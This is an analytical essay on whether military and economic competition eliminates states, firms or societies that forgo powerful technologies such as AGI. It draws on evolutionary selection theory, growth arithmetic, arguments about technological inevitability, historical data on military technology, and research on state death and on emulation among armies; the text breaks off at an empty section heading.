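# Competitive selection against actors that exercise technological restraint

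## What technological restraint is and how competition can select against it

Technological restraint is an actor's lasting choice not to develop or use a technology that it could have and that would increase its power. The actor may be a state, a firm, a religious community or, in discussions of the far future, a colony on another planet. According to a long-standing argument, such choices cannot last among rivals. A restraining actor, which forgoes a powerful technology, grows more slowly or fights less well than an adopting actor, which uses it, and given enough time adopting actors make up nearly all of the world. This would be a case of selection, in which traits become more or less common or influential because the actors that have them grow, shrink or disappear at different rates.

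The argument applies most directly to a multipolar order, a world with several independent powers, none able to impose rules on the rest. The opposite is a world with a dominant enforcer, an actor that can impose rules on all others. Philosophers call such an enforcer a "singleton" if it is the single highest decision-maker in the world. A dominant enforcer could forbid a technology everywhere, so that nobody would lose ground by obeying. Without one, a power that gives up a technology has no assurance that it won't lose ground to its rivals. Much of the current interest in the question comes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. AGI might strengthen its users more than any earlier technology has, and some people think it is too dangerous to build.

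### Restraint, incapacity, delay and safe use

*Paths Untaken*, a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay by Matthijs Maas, describes restraint as a decision to refrain "indefinitely" from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. A government that pauses a programme for ten years to study the risks is delaying rather than exercising restraint, and it may still end up with everything its rivals have.

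Restraint also differs from incapacity. A country that has no nuclear weapon because it lacks the engineers or the money to build one is not exercising restraint. Neither is a society that has never thought of an invention. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and nobody in that time had rejected it. Maas also cites England, which went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Investors stayed away, but no one had considered the sawmill and decided that the country should do without it.

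Restraint and incapacity can look the same from the outside, which makes cases of restraint hard to count. When a state drops a weapons project, later observers tend to assume that the weapon would never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas thinks this habit leads people to underestimate how often restraint has happened, though he grants that some projects did end because officials thought them unworkable, too costly or redundant. Counting every abandoned project as restraint would therefore overstate how common it is, but attributing them all to incapacity would leave no case that could count against the view that competition defeats restraint.

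AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower test. It looks for cases where an actor gave up a technology that it could expect to provide substantial value, because of downsides that would not directly affect it, such as harm to other people. The project records how much value the actor gave up, which helps screen out technologies that nobody much wanted. The test is too narrow for a study of selection, because a state that forgoes a weapon from fear of its own accidents loses the same military strength as one that forgoes it on principle. Motive still affects how long restraint lasts, because a moral objection could survive safety improvements that may end a fear of accidents.

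Using a technology safely does not count as restraint under this definition. A country that builds nuclear power stations with thick containment walls and strict inspections is still using nuclear power. Its precautions cost money and may make it grow slightly more slowly than a less careful neighbour, but it gets most of the benefit. The same applies to a company that develops AGI and tests it at length before release. Some actors also forgo one use of a technology and keep another. A country that runs reactors but chooses not to build nuclear weapons is exercising restraint on weapons while adopting nuclear electricity.

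### What selection needs

The usual statement of the conditions for selection comes from biology. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. He specified no mechanism of inheritance and said that it could be cultural.

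Applied to technological restraint, the principles become three requirements, any of which can fail separately. First, actors must differ in whether they exercise restraint. If every power keeps a ban, or every power breaks it, selection cannot occur. Second, the difference must affect their success. Forgoing a prestigious supersonic airliner that loses money on every flight does not put a country at a competitive disadvantage. Third, the difference must persist. If governments adopt and drop a ban with each election, no country exercises restraint long enough to count as a restrained actor.

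Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, argued that selection does not require reproduction. If so, it can act on states and firms, which do not have offspring as animals do. Selection needs only variation that affects fitness and "memory", a correlation between the make-up of a population at one time and its make-up later. Fitness here means an individual's capacity to maintain or raise its type's share of the population, so a state can be fit by lasting and growing. If nothing replenishes the population, selection can sort existing types but can hardly build new adaptations, and the population eventually dies out. Sorting is enough for the claim that competition selects against restraint, because the claim is only that one existing type becomes rare, and selection does not have to explain how anyone invented the technology.

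Cumulative selection works only if gains last long enough to build on. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, illustrates this with Richard Dawkins's thought experiment about a combination lock with 23 wheels of letters. At one guess a second, someone spinning all the wheels at random would need about 10^25 years to hit a chosen phrase, while someone who keeps each correct letter as it turns up needs about ten minutes. If correct letters slip back too often, they are lost as fast as they are found, and the search becomes effectively random again. Arthur calls the point where this happens the error threshold. The argument that competition selects against restraint doesn't have to explain how complex adaptations build up, as the lock does, but it also requires continuity. If two rival countries each spend half their time under a ban, in no fixed order, neither has a lasting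 disadvantage. And if voters repeal a ban after twenty years, competition with other countries may have had nothing to do with its disappearance.

### Four outcomes

A restraining actor can lose out in four ways, and writers often run them together.

| Outcome | What happens to the actor | What happens to its restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking share | Survives and may grow, but rivals grow faster | Continues in a smaller part of the world |
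| Destruction | Ends as a separate actor through conquest, collapse or bankruptcy | Ends with the actor |
| Absorption | Loses its separate way of life through trade, emigration or cultural pull, without conquest | Fades as members leave or change their habits |
| Emulation | Survives by copying a more successful rival | Ends by the actor's own decision |

Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, expected competition to push rival states to copy the military innovations of the most capable state among them.

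Schmookler gives a similar list in his 1984 book on power and social evolution. He imagines a group of tribes living within reach of one another, all but one of which want peace. The ambitious tribe exterminates one neighbour and subjugates another; a third flees to poor and inaccessible land, and a fourth arms itself and reorganises until it resembles the aggressor. Schmookler concludes that the ways of power spread in every case. He calls the subjugated tribe's fate absorption, but the table counts it as destruction because a conqueror brings it about. The tribe that flees keeps its customs but loses most of its territory, so it counts as a shrinking share. The list omits a society that nobody attacks but that its neighbours outgrow.

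A tribe that copies its enemy's weapons keeps its members, land and language, so anyone who cares about the tribe will find this far better than extermination. But people who wanted the tribe to stay unarmed because the weapons endanger everybody will see little difference between the two outcomes.

The outcomes also require different evidence. Output or population figures can show a shrinking share, and destruction usually leaves a record of war or bankruptcy. Emulation is harder to establish, because a country may take up a technology out of fear of a rival or because its own citizens want it. Schmookler concedes that although the main trends in the history of civilisation have increased competitive power, this does not prove that selection for power caused them, since many of the same changes helped societies reach other goals. He gives the examples of antibiotics and fine silks, which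 can spread because people choose them.

### The arithmetic of a shrinking share

Selection can happen without conflict or scarcity. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in a flask with more nutrient broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, it makes up a growing share of the population, even though it takes nothing from the other.

The same reasoning gives a formula for two actors that each grow at a constant rate. Let s0 be the restraining actor's share of the total at the start, gR its growth rate, and gA the growth rate of the adopting actor. After t years the restraining actor's size is proportional to s0·e^(gR·t) and the adopting actor's to (1 − s0)·e^(gA·t). Dividing the first by the sum of the two and simplifying gives the restraining actor's share:

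s(t) = s0 / (s0 + (1 − s0)e^((gA − gR)t))

The growth rates affect the result only through the gap between them. Suppose the two actors start out equal and grow with continuous compounding, the restraining actor at 1% a year and the adopting actor at 2%.

| Years | Restraining actor's size (start = 1) | Adopting actor's size (start = 1) | Restraining actor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
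| 100 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 27% |
| 200 | 7.4 | 55 | 12% |
| 500 | 148 | 22,026 | 0.7% |

A gap of one percentage point might escape notice in any single decade, but it leaves the restraining actor with about a quarter of the total after a century and almost none after five. This is slow by biological standards. Lewontin describes a gene in the evening primrose for which pollen grains carrying it outcompete their rivals by 2.7 to 1, enough to cut the losing type's frequency tenfold in 2.3 generations. Selection in the example above takes a century to shift the ratio between the two actors as much as one generation does in the primrose.

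As the second column shows, the restraining actor is 148 times as large after 500 years as when it began. If its population has stayed the same, its people are 148 times as rich. A falling share alone therefore does not prove that an actor is being eliminated. New Zealand produces well under 1% of the world's output but is independent and prosperous. A small share becomes dangerous when larger rivals can use their size to conquer the smaller actor or to buy up something it needs. The formula does not account for either possibility.

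It also leaves out changes in the gap between growth rates. If the restraining actor in the example gives up its restraint after ten years and then grows as fast as its rival, its share settles at about 47.5%, which is why a delay reduces an actor's share much less than lasting restraint does. A technology that makes its user 20% larger once, without changing its later growth rate, would lower the other side's share from 50% to about 45%, where it would stay. With a gap of a tenth of a percentage point, the fall to 27% takes a thousand years. Growth whose percentage rate itself rises over time (superexponential growth) could widen the gap and make these declines much faster. Emulation does not fit the curve. If a restraining actor with 27% of the total decides to copy its rival, the share held under restraint falls from 27% to zero in the time the copying takes.

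### Where the Darwinian analogy is weak

Social scientists have long distrusted evolutionary language, partly because racial theories once used it. In *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, the political theorist Bagg (2017) raises a more practical objection. Bagg argues that even if every social practice of interest exists because selection favoured it, knowing this would rarely help explain a particular practice.

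One reason is that many pressures act at once. A biologist studying an animal's behaviour can start from a short list of functions, such as finding food, avoiding predators and attracting mates, but societies gain and lose members for contradictory reasons. In Bagg's examples, capitalism draws migrants to the United States, while the rejection of capitalist modernity draws recruits to the Islamic State. Researchers cannot separate such causes by experiment because they cannot randomly assign religions or social norms to societies. A country that forgoes a technology and then declines will also differ from its rivals in geography, government and luck, so it may be impossible to tell how much of the decline came from the missing technology.

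Bagg adds that the well-supported cases tend to be obvious. Historians could learn without evolutionary theory that irrigation helped the Sumerians outgrow other groups, or that horsemanship helped the Mongols conquer much of Asia. Bagg sees somewhat more value in the study of firms, where a way of organising work can spread because it is profitable, even if no manager understands why. By the same logic, a firm could lose its market through an act of restraint that nobody there had thought of as costly.

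These objections weaken explanations of the past more than they weaken the claim that a large and lasting advantage eventually affects the outcome of competition. Bagg accepts that claim for irrigation and advanced weapons. It is hard to know in advance whether a new technology will give such an advantage, and the historical record is a biased guide. In *No True Scotland*, a post on the blog criticalmaas, Maas points to established civilisations that fell to rivals lacking their technology, as some did to the Sea Peoples at the end of the Bronze Age, and to societies without central bureaucracies that prospered beside empires or outlasted them. Many such peoples left few traces, so inferring what makes a society competitive from those that left monuments and archives introduces survivorship bias. Even in biology, there was little evidence for selection among whole groups when Lewontin wrote,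 and he was surprised that so many of his colleagues accepted the idea anyway.

Evolutionary reasoning guards against the common mistake of assuming that a practice that spreads must be beneficial. Bagg points out that a practice can spread without benefiting anyone, because its spread shows only that it is good at spreading. A forecast that restraint will lose is therefore no reason to think it deserves to lose.

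In Bagg's view, people who want to stop a harmful practice have to change the conditions that make it advantageous, because persuading one society at a time is not enough. A society can forgo a practice that would make it stronger, as Ming China may have done when it abandoned its great voyages of exploration in the fifteenth century. But as long as advanced weapons and hierarchical states helped societies to win wars, Bagg argues, someone would eventually have used them, and they would have spread by "conquest or defensive imitation". This argument depends heavily on someone eventually adopting the practice, which is most likely where many actors could obtain the technology and the first to use it would survive. If only two or three powers could build it, or if it might destroy its builder, that could take a very long time.

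## The argument that competition forces every technology on everyone

Andrew Schmookler's *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984) takes its title from his story of neighbouring tribes, in which one aggressor spreads the ways of power to all the rest. Schmookler calls this the "theft of free human choice", because a single tribe can decide how the whole region will live, however many of its neighbours prefer peace.

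In the opening chapter, also published on OpEdNews, Schmookler argues that a tribe can hold out against an aggressor with a stronger weapon or better organisation only by adopting something similar. He compares this to moths that evolved darker colouring under pressure from predators, except that people can foresee a threat and adapt on purpose instead of waiting for a chance mutation. Neighbours may therefore imitate the aggressor long before any conquest, so a technology can spread through a region without a war.

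Schmookler argues that being out of an aggressor's reach protects a society only temporarily. The civilisations of Asia could carry on as before while competition in Europe was producing powerful nation-states, but over the past three centuries the Europeans became strong enough to threaten them too. Schmookler also argues that conquest does not always transform the losers. Wars among Europe's industrial powers changed the defeated societies rather little, and so did Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Schmookler expects the deepest changes where the victor won because of a major cultural difference that affects power. This would include cases where a country lost a war because it had refused a technology.

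### Dafoe's theory of military and economic competition

The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed a similar idea into a general theory in his 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes societies more than they shape it. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss one another's claims. Many historians and sociologists of technology are instead constructivists. They study how particular people designed particular things, such as the bicycle, and find dead ends and competing visions where a determinist would expect a fixed path.

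Dafoe argues that military and economic competition keep technology, and the societies that use it, on fairly predictable paths, a theory he calls "military–economic adaptationism". In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he answered the old slogan against determinism that technology "merely opens the door" by saying that competition then "forces us through". In his account, many groups can ignore a new technology at first. Once one group gains an advantage from it, competition eventually forces the others to adopt it or lose their resources to that group.

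Dafoe uses the spread of farming as an example. The health and welfare of the median person probably fell for a long time after the agricultural revolution, yet farming societies took over most of the world. Dafoe concludes that history is not simply the sum of what people try to achieve. The example does not prove that competition forced farming on people, since the first farmers could have chosen it for its immediate benefits without foreseeing the later consequences. But a theory of competition would predict that a practice can spread while making people worse off.

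Dafoe thinks that determinists and constructivists can both be right, depending mainly on the scale at which they look. Close up, inventors and officials make real choices, and the bicycle could have taken another form. Over centuries and across the world, transport gets faster, buildings get taller and societies use more energy. The theory therefore does little to predict what a given country will do in a given decade, and a government could refuse a technology for thirty years without contradicting it. It also suggests that competition selects for functions more than for particular devices, so an army may need to move as fast as its rivals without needing the same engine.

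Critics of this view worry that talk of inevitability discourages citizens from imagining alternatives. Dafoe answers that people who want to change history need to know where the system will resist change, so they can put their effort where it will have a lasting effect.

### The Mechanize essay

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, make a much stronger claim. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone now chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, which people can delay with barriers but not stop.

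Much of the essay's evidence consists of inventions that two people made independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found that he could make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The essay also quotes the sociologist Robert Merton, who considered multiple discovery the normal pattern in science and thought that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

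The other main evidence is the resemblance between isolated civilisations. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigated farmland, cities on rectangular grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

They narrow the claim by accepting that countries can regulate or delay a technology. In their view, countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar cost. Human cloning has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, so they consider its absence weak evidence that restraint can last. But they think it is impossible to forgo a technology that brings quick and overwhelming economic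 or military advantages. They put AI in this class because it could raise productivity in almost every kind of work, and they expect any nation that refuses it to fall far behind.

The historical cases offered for this narrower claim are not equally relevant. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and abandoned the effort within five years. Neither government was forgoing the technology. Britain kept using its machines and wanted to preserve its advantage, so the ban's failure shows only that rivals are hard to exclude. Nuclear weapons are a closer match because they have no real substitute and several states built them despite international opposition, but most states have not built them. Many countries can therefore do without a technology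 even when it is impossible to keep it out of the world.

### The argument in five premises

Schmookler, Dafoe and the founders of Mechanize claim different amounts, but their reasoning can be put in a common form:

1. The technology adds to the power of those who use it.
2. The restraining actor has no adequate substitute.
3. The difference in power keeps growing, or adopting actors use it to displace the restraining actor.
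4. Nobody protects the restraining actor.
5. The adopting actors do not ruin themselves first.

Conclusion: in the long run, restraint disappears.

The argument also assumes that somebody will adopt the technology and that the rivals can affect one another. If all its assumptions hold, a restraining actor either gives in, falls to a rival or shrinks to a negligible share of the world. An actor that shrinks this way still exists and still exercises restraint, so "disappears" must also cover restraint that survives but no longer matters to what happens in the world.

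Each premise rules out one way restraint could last. If the technology adds no power, rivals gain nothing by using it. For example, the United States landed people on the Moon and the Soviet Union never did, but this gave the United States no permanent hold over the Soviet Union. Power here has to include wealth as well as weapons, since a rich neighbour can buy what it needs to win.

Substitutes matter because competition rewards results, whatever technology produces them. A country without nuclear power stations can run its factories on gas and lose only the difference in cost. Even a poor substitute may be adequate if it performs the one function whose absence a rival could exploit, such as defending the border.

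A restraining actor can stay behind its rivals indefinitely and still survive, unless the gap keeps growing or a rival acts to displace it. If the technology gives rivals only a one-time boost, the restraining actor's share falls once and then settles. Even a constant gap is dangerous if a rival decides to exploit it, since an army with better guns can conquer its neighbour without first widening its lead. The premise therefore combines two claims, that rivals will outgrow the restraining actor and that they will deliberately displace it. Each needs its own evidence, since a study of growth rates, for example, cannot show that rich countries will invade poorer ones.

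Weak actors need not lose if others protect them. Germany and Japan have no nuclear weapons, but the United States has promised to defend both. The tribes in Schmookler's parable have no protector, and the parable would end differently if something restrained the struggle for power between societies. Schmookler blames the violence of history mainly on the lack of any such mechanism in civilisation as a whole.

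Finally, a technology could destroy the actors who use it before they outgrow or conquer anyone. An actor that had refused the technology would then inherit whatever they left, unless the disaster reached that actor too.

The conclusion sets no time limit for adoption, so it is compatible with centuries of successful restraint. This is one reason a single example, such as Tokugawa Japan, which is often cited for turning away from firearms, cannot refute it. The lack of a time limit also makes the conclusion less useful to a government deciding what to do over the next twenty years.

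### What double inventions show

Independent inventions support only one part of this argument, the assumption that somebody will adopt the technology. If Hall had lost interest in aluminium, Héroult would have produced the same process in the same year. An engineer who declines out of conscience to invent something will usually just delay it, often briefly. The same is probably true of a company with several close competitors.

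Double inventions do not show that nobody can refuse a technology. Hall and Héroult both wanted cheap aluminium, and neither the United States nor France had any reason to do without it. Evidence on whether a society can turn down a powerful technology has to come from societies that tried, and the double inventions include none. A list of inventions also leaves out whatever people decided not to develop. Merton's claim covers only discoveries that somebody made, so it would remain true even if people had declined to pursue many others.

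The pairs are also less independent than they look. Whittle and von Ohain drew on much the same physics, and both wanted to make aircraft fly faster. Two people with the same training and goal will often reach the same answer, but this is little evidence of what people with another goal would do. The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish avoids this problem, but the Spanish overthrew the Aztec state within about two years, helped by local allies and by differences that included steel, horses and ocean-going ships. That outcome fits the view that falling behind is dangerous, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that all societies arrive at the same technologies in the same order, because there would then be no laggards for competition to remove.

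### Replies to the claim of inevitability

Drago (2025) answered the Mechanize essay in *Technocalvinism*, three weeks after it appeared. The title compares the essay's outlook to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops AI models meant to serve individual users, so both sides of the dispute have a product to promote.

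Drago's counterexamples are mostly technologies that societies could have used and didn't. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but built no carts. Drago disputes the explanation historians often give, a lack of draught animals, because wheelbarrows and handcarts need none, and because the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. The Greeks built a mechanical astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. The knowledge of how to make Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states.

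These cases are evidence against a fixed order of invention. They are weaker evidence that restraint can survive competition, since there is no sign that the Aztecs considered carts and rejected them, and the Romans' successors did not choose to forget how to make concrete. Drago also says that the stateless societies lacked the kind of competition that produces states. Dafoe's theory would predict the same, since it applies only where rivals compete.

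Defenders of the essay could respond that everybody got the wheel in the end. Drago objects that this shows diffusion, not invention, and that a prediction with no time limit cannot be falsified. But diffusion is what matters for the survival of restraint, because a country faces the same disadvantage whether its rival invented a weapon or bought it. Drago has a stronger, related objection that Barnett and colleagues seem to judge how useful a technology is by whether people developed it. By that reasoning, any technology people go without must not have offered a decisive advantage, so no example could count against the theory. The remedy is to estimate the advantage, the substitutes and the available protection before looking at what happened.

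Renewable energy is Drago's best case because people changed the conditions of competition. Solar and wind power once cost far more than coal. Governments and investors supported them anyway, costs fell as production grew, and both can now compete with fossil fuels on price. In terms of the five premises, people built the missing substitute. Drago hopes for something similar in AI: tools that make human workers more productive, models that act for a single user, and powerful systems limited to narrow fields. Barnett and colleagues expect such tools to lose in the long run because a person remains the bottleneck. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once. Drago admits there is no guarantee that assisted workers will keep up. A country that chose this path would still use AI and would hold back only from systems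 that replace people.

The picture of a stream also leaves out the possibility that humanity gets better at acting together. The argument assumes permanent rivalry without proving it. Coordination between countries is poor today, but it depends on institutions and technologies that people can improve. A civilisation able to make and keep collective decisions could choose among technologies in a way that rivals cannot. It is unclear whether coordination will improve in time, because AI may meanwhile leave most people with much less bargaining power.

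Belief in inevitability may itself make a technology harder to refuse. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) predates the Mechanize essay and addresses a longer tradition. It traces the competitive argument to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 included the desire for advantage among his reasons for expecting superhuman machines. He thought the prize was so large that people would do anything to get there first. Fisher and Severini observe that states and companies that think AGI is certain to come have a strong motive to race for it. If AGI does become inevitable, they add, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was.

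They also place a heavy burden of proof on anyone who calls AGI inevitable, since that claim requires certainty that machines can reach human-level intelligence and that past trends will continue. The point about beliefs holds even if AGI is clearly feasible. Two governments might each prefer that nobody build a technology, yet both build it because each expects the other to. Changing those expectations could change the outcome, but it would not stop a rival that wants the technology for its own sake, as in Schmookler's parable.

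### Ten thousand years of military technology

Single examples can support either side, so a systematic record is more useful. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) examined what drove the spread of military technology from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. They chose 35 areas around the world, each about 100 kilometres across, and identified the 373 polities (independent political units, from villages to empires) that held them at each century mark. For each polity, they recorded whether it made significant use of each of 46 military technologies, including metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, transport animals and fortifications, and combined the answers into a score.

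One theory the researchers tested is that more people produce more inventions, and that existing inventions make new ones easier. In symbols, dT/dt = kNT, where T is the level of technology, N is world population and k is a constant. Other theories focus on contact between societies, or on breakthroughs such as iron and cavalry that force neighbours to respond. The researchers' regression predicts an area's score from conditions one century earlier, which helps to separate causes from effects, but they call their causal conclusions provisional.

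An area's own earlier score was by far the best predictor. The other results, in standardised units that allow comparison, were as follows:

| Condition one century earlier | Effect on the military technology score |
|---|---|
| Spread of iron and cavalry | 0.047 |
| World population | 0.039 |
| High scores in areas with related languages | 0.037 |
| Closeness to the Silk Routes between East and West | 0.027 |
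| Farm yields | 0.020 (less robust) |
| Size of the polity | No consistent effect |
| Sophistication of its government, money and infrastructure | No consistent effect |

The last two rows matter most for the argument about competition. Turchin and colleagues had expected large, well-organised polities to acquire weapons faster, but found that a polity's arsenal depended much more on the network of contact and rivalry around it. Arabia had fairly small polities in the early first millennium AD, yet it adopted much of the Eurasian military package around 300 AD, as trade drew it closer to the Persian and Roman empires. Areas also grew more alike. The first to share at least ten specific technologies with another area did so between 3000 and 2500 BC, and more joined them as the network expanded.

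This is good evidence for Dafoe's claim that outside pressure matters more at large scales than the character of any one society. It is weaker evidence about why a given society adopted a weapon. The Silk Routes carried knowledge as well as threats, so a society's closeness to them cannot show whether it copied a weapon out of fear or only because it had learned that the weapon existed. Distance between areas had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for the other factors, though it should have had one if each society copied its nearest rivals. The study also does not distinguish societies that adopted a weapon from those whose conquerors brought it.

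Turchin and colleagues did not set out to measure refusal, so their scores record that a technology was absent but not whether anyone had rejected it. Some areas also lost technologies for a time. Because the data have only one observation per century, a kingdom that refused to adopt cavalry for sixty years before giving in could look the same as one that adopted it at once.

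## States that fail to copy their rivals

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) contains the best-known account of why rival states come to resemble one another. It starts from anarchy, which in international relations theory means only that no authority above states protects them or enforces their agreements. Each state has to look after itself, and Waltz assumes that it wants at least to survive. When one state raises a better army, its neighbours are in more danger, even if they have not changed.

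Waltz thought that two processes make states more alike. Through socialization, members of a group take on its usual ways of behaving, because the others reward those who conform and make life harder for those who don't. Through competition, successful states set a standard, and states that fall short of it suffer. Waltz's main example is Prussia, which defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71 with the help of a general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned mobilisation and campaigns in peacetime. The other large powers of continental Europe soon copied the staff system, and so did Japan. Each government acted out of its own fears, without intending to make the world's armies alike. Britain and the United States did not copy the system, and Waltz thought this was because they were outside the immediate arena of competition.

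Waltz applied the same reasoning to diplomacy. The Bolsheviks rejected diplomatic conventions after the 1917 revolution, and Trotsky expected to issue a few proclamations as foreign minister and then close the ministry. By 1922 Soviet diplomats were making deals with Germany much as diplomats from any other state would.

Competitive selection does not require governments to be wise. *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Rendall, 2022) traces the argument to economists such as Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, who held that markets remove unprofitable firms whatever their managers believe. *Reckless States and Realism* (Mearsheimer, 2009) stresses that Waltz expected states to act foolishly quite often and to suffer for it. Waltz told a conference in 2008 that "state learning is not impressive". This remark is hard to reconcile with the Prussian example, because a state can copy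 a rival only if someone in its government has noticed what the rival is doing right.

### Elimination and emulation

Waltz wrote that if some states do relatively well, others will emulate them or "fall by the wayside". Imitation and elimination are different mechanisms, with different implications for a state that forgoes a weapon or an industry.

| | Elimination | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| A state forgoes a weapon | It keeps its policy, loses a war to a rival that has the weapon, and ceases to exist | It acquires the weapon, probably soon after seeing a rival win with it |
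| A state forgoes an industry | Its revenue and arms production fall behind until it cannot defend itself | It builds the industry once reliance on foreign suppliers looks dangerous |
| Evidence to look for | Refusing states die more often than adopting ones | Refusals end soon after a rival's success, and soonest in the most exposed states |

Waltz's labels do not match these columns neatly. Rendall classes imitation as socialization, but Waltz, in his passage on the Prussian staff, treats it as an effect of competition.

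The pressure to copy an industry should be slower and less certain than the pressure to copy a weapon. Generals across Europe can learn what a new rifle does from a single war, but a country without steelworks can buy guns abroad for as long as someone will sell them. Waltz expected successful states to limit their dependence on others, so his theory predicts trouble for such a country, though perhaps only when a supplier turns hostile.

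Emulation also depends to some extent on elimination. A government that copies its neighbour's army out of fear must believe that states without such armies are sometimes eliminated. If enough governments act on that belief, few states will be eliminated, partly because of the pressure to copy.

### How often states die

Critics of Waltz have long objected that states die too rarely for selection to have much effect. Rendall notes that countries as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea all survive, so many kinds of foreign policy must be compatible with survival.

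The political scientist Tanisha Fazal, in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. The definition covers some occupations as well as annexations, so the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq count. Between 1816 and 1945, a state died every three years on average, and the world then had roughly a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently. Nearly half the states on a map of 1816 no longer exist, according to Fazal's *State Death*, although some, such as Bavaria and Baden, joined a larger country by treaty.

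At these rates, elimination is too common to dismiss, but it seems to work slowly. If about 65 states existed at a time, one state death every three years gave each an average risk of around 0.5% a year. Suppose that adopting states faced that risk, that restraint doubled it to 1%, and that half of all states exercised restraint at the start. With no new states and no copying, restraining states would still make up 38% of the survivors after a century and 27% after two. By comparison, Europe's major armies copied the Prussian staff system within a few decades.

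Nobody knows whether restraint doubles a state's risk of dying. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, compared states by their position, power and alliances, not by the technologies they had refused. The clearest risk factor was being a buffer state, one that lies between two rivals. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer and gain an advantage, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland between 1772 and 1795, and Japan annexed Korea in the early twentieth century after wars with China and Russia. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) adds that states are more likely to die when they become involved in disputes over territory.

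The link between power and survival, however, was weak. In *How States Die*, Lemke (2025) found a similar result using a much larger set of states that included self-governing territories without diplomatic recognition. Strength was unrelated to state death, and states that won conflicts did not last longer.

This counts against the view that falling behind in power is fatal, but it does not show that weapons are useless. Strong states get into more dangerous quarrels, and a weak state may survive because nobody wants its land. General measures of power also cannot show what happens to a state that is strong in most respects but lacks one decisive weapon.

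Copying rivals did not guarantee survival either. The Sikh kingdom of Punjab hired veterans of Napoleon's armies to train its troops and built up a modern artillery, yet Britain annexed it in 1849 after two hard wars. Fazal explains such cases partly by diplomacy. Britain signed treaties with Punjab and other Indian states but never opened diplomatic missions there. African and Asian states that had only commercial deals with the colonial powers were more likely to lose their independence than countries that hosted those powers' embassies and consulates.

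After 1945 violent state death almost ceased. Fazal attributes the change mainly to a norm against territorial conquest, which the United States helped to write into the UN Charter and had the strength to enforce. She also mentions nuclear weapons, the stability of the Cold War rivalry and the growth of trade, which let countries get one another's resources without fighting. With less to fear from their neighbours, some governments stopped keeping up with their rivals. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to hold the country's borders. This is what one would expect if the danger of being eliminated drives states to copy their rivals.

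The norm against conquest may not last. In a 2014 interview with E-International Relations, Tanisha Fazal described Ukraine as in some ways a buffer between NATO and Russia, and said she did not necessarily expect the norm to last forever. Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 tested it more severely than anything since the Second World War. A state that gives up a weapon because it no longer expects countries to be conquered is relying on a norm that could change much faster than the state could rebuild an arms industry.

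About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back, often because their people resisted foreign rule. But a restored state may abandon the policy that left it exposed. The Netherlands was neutral when Germany overran it in 1940, and in 1949 it became a founding member of NATO.

### The armies of South America

In *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007), João Resende-Santos compares Argentina, Brazil and Chile from about 1870 to 1930 to examine when states copy others and which ones they copy.

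Chile began copying the German military before Argentina and Brazil did. It had beaten Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific (1879–83), but feared a war of revenge and had a border dispute with Argentina. In 1885 it hired a Prussian officer, Emil Körner, to reform its military training. Argentina answered with a war academy staffed by German officers, and the two countries introduced conscription in 1900 and 1901. Brazil was in less danger and started later. It sent officers to train in Germany before the First World War, then brought in a French mission after Germany lost.

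Resende-Santos argues that outside threats explain when and how thoroughly each country copied, while success in war explains whom it chose to copy. Brazil's change of teachers after 1918 fits this argument well, as does its late start, which prestige alone would not explain. But German arms makers had commercial reasons to promote German methods, so some of the copying may have been due as much to their sales efforts as to outside threats.

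All three countries were still intact when they changed their armies, and all three still exist, which fits Schmookler's point that imitation can come long before any conquest. But none of them had rejected a modern army on principle. They were behind and had no strong reason to stay there once the danger was plain. A government with a serious objection to a weapon might hold out longer, but how much longer can't be estimated from three countries that imitated willingly.

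### Surviving and remaining a great power

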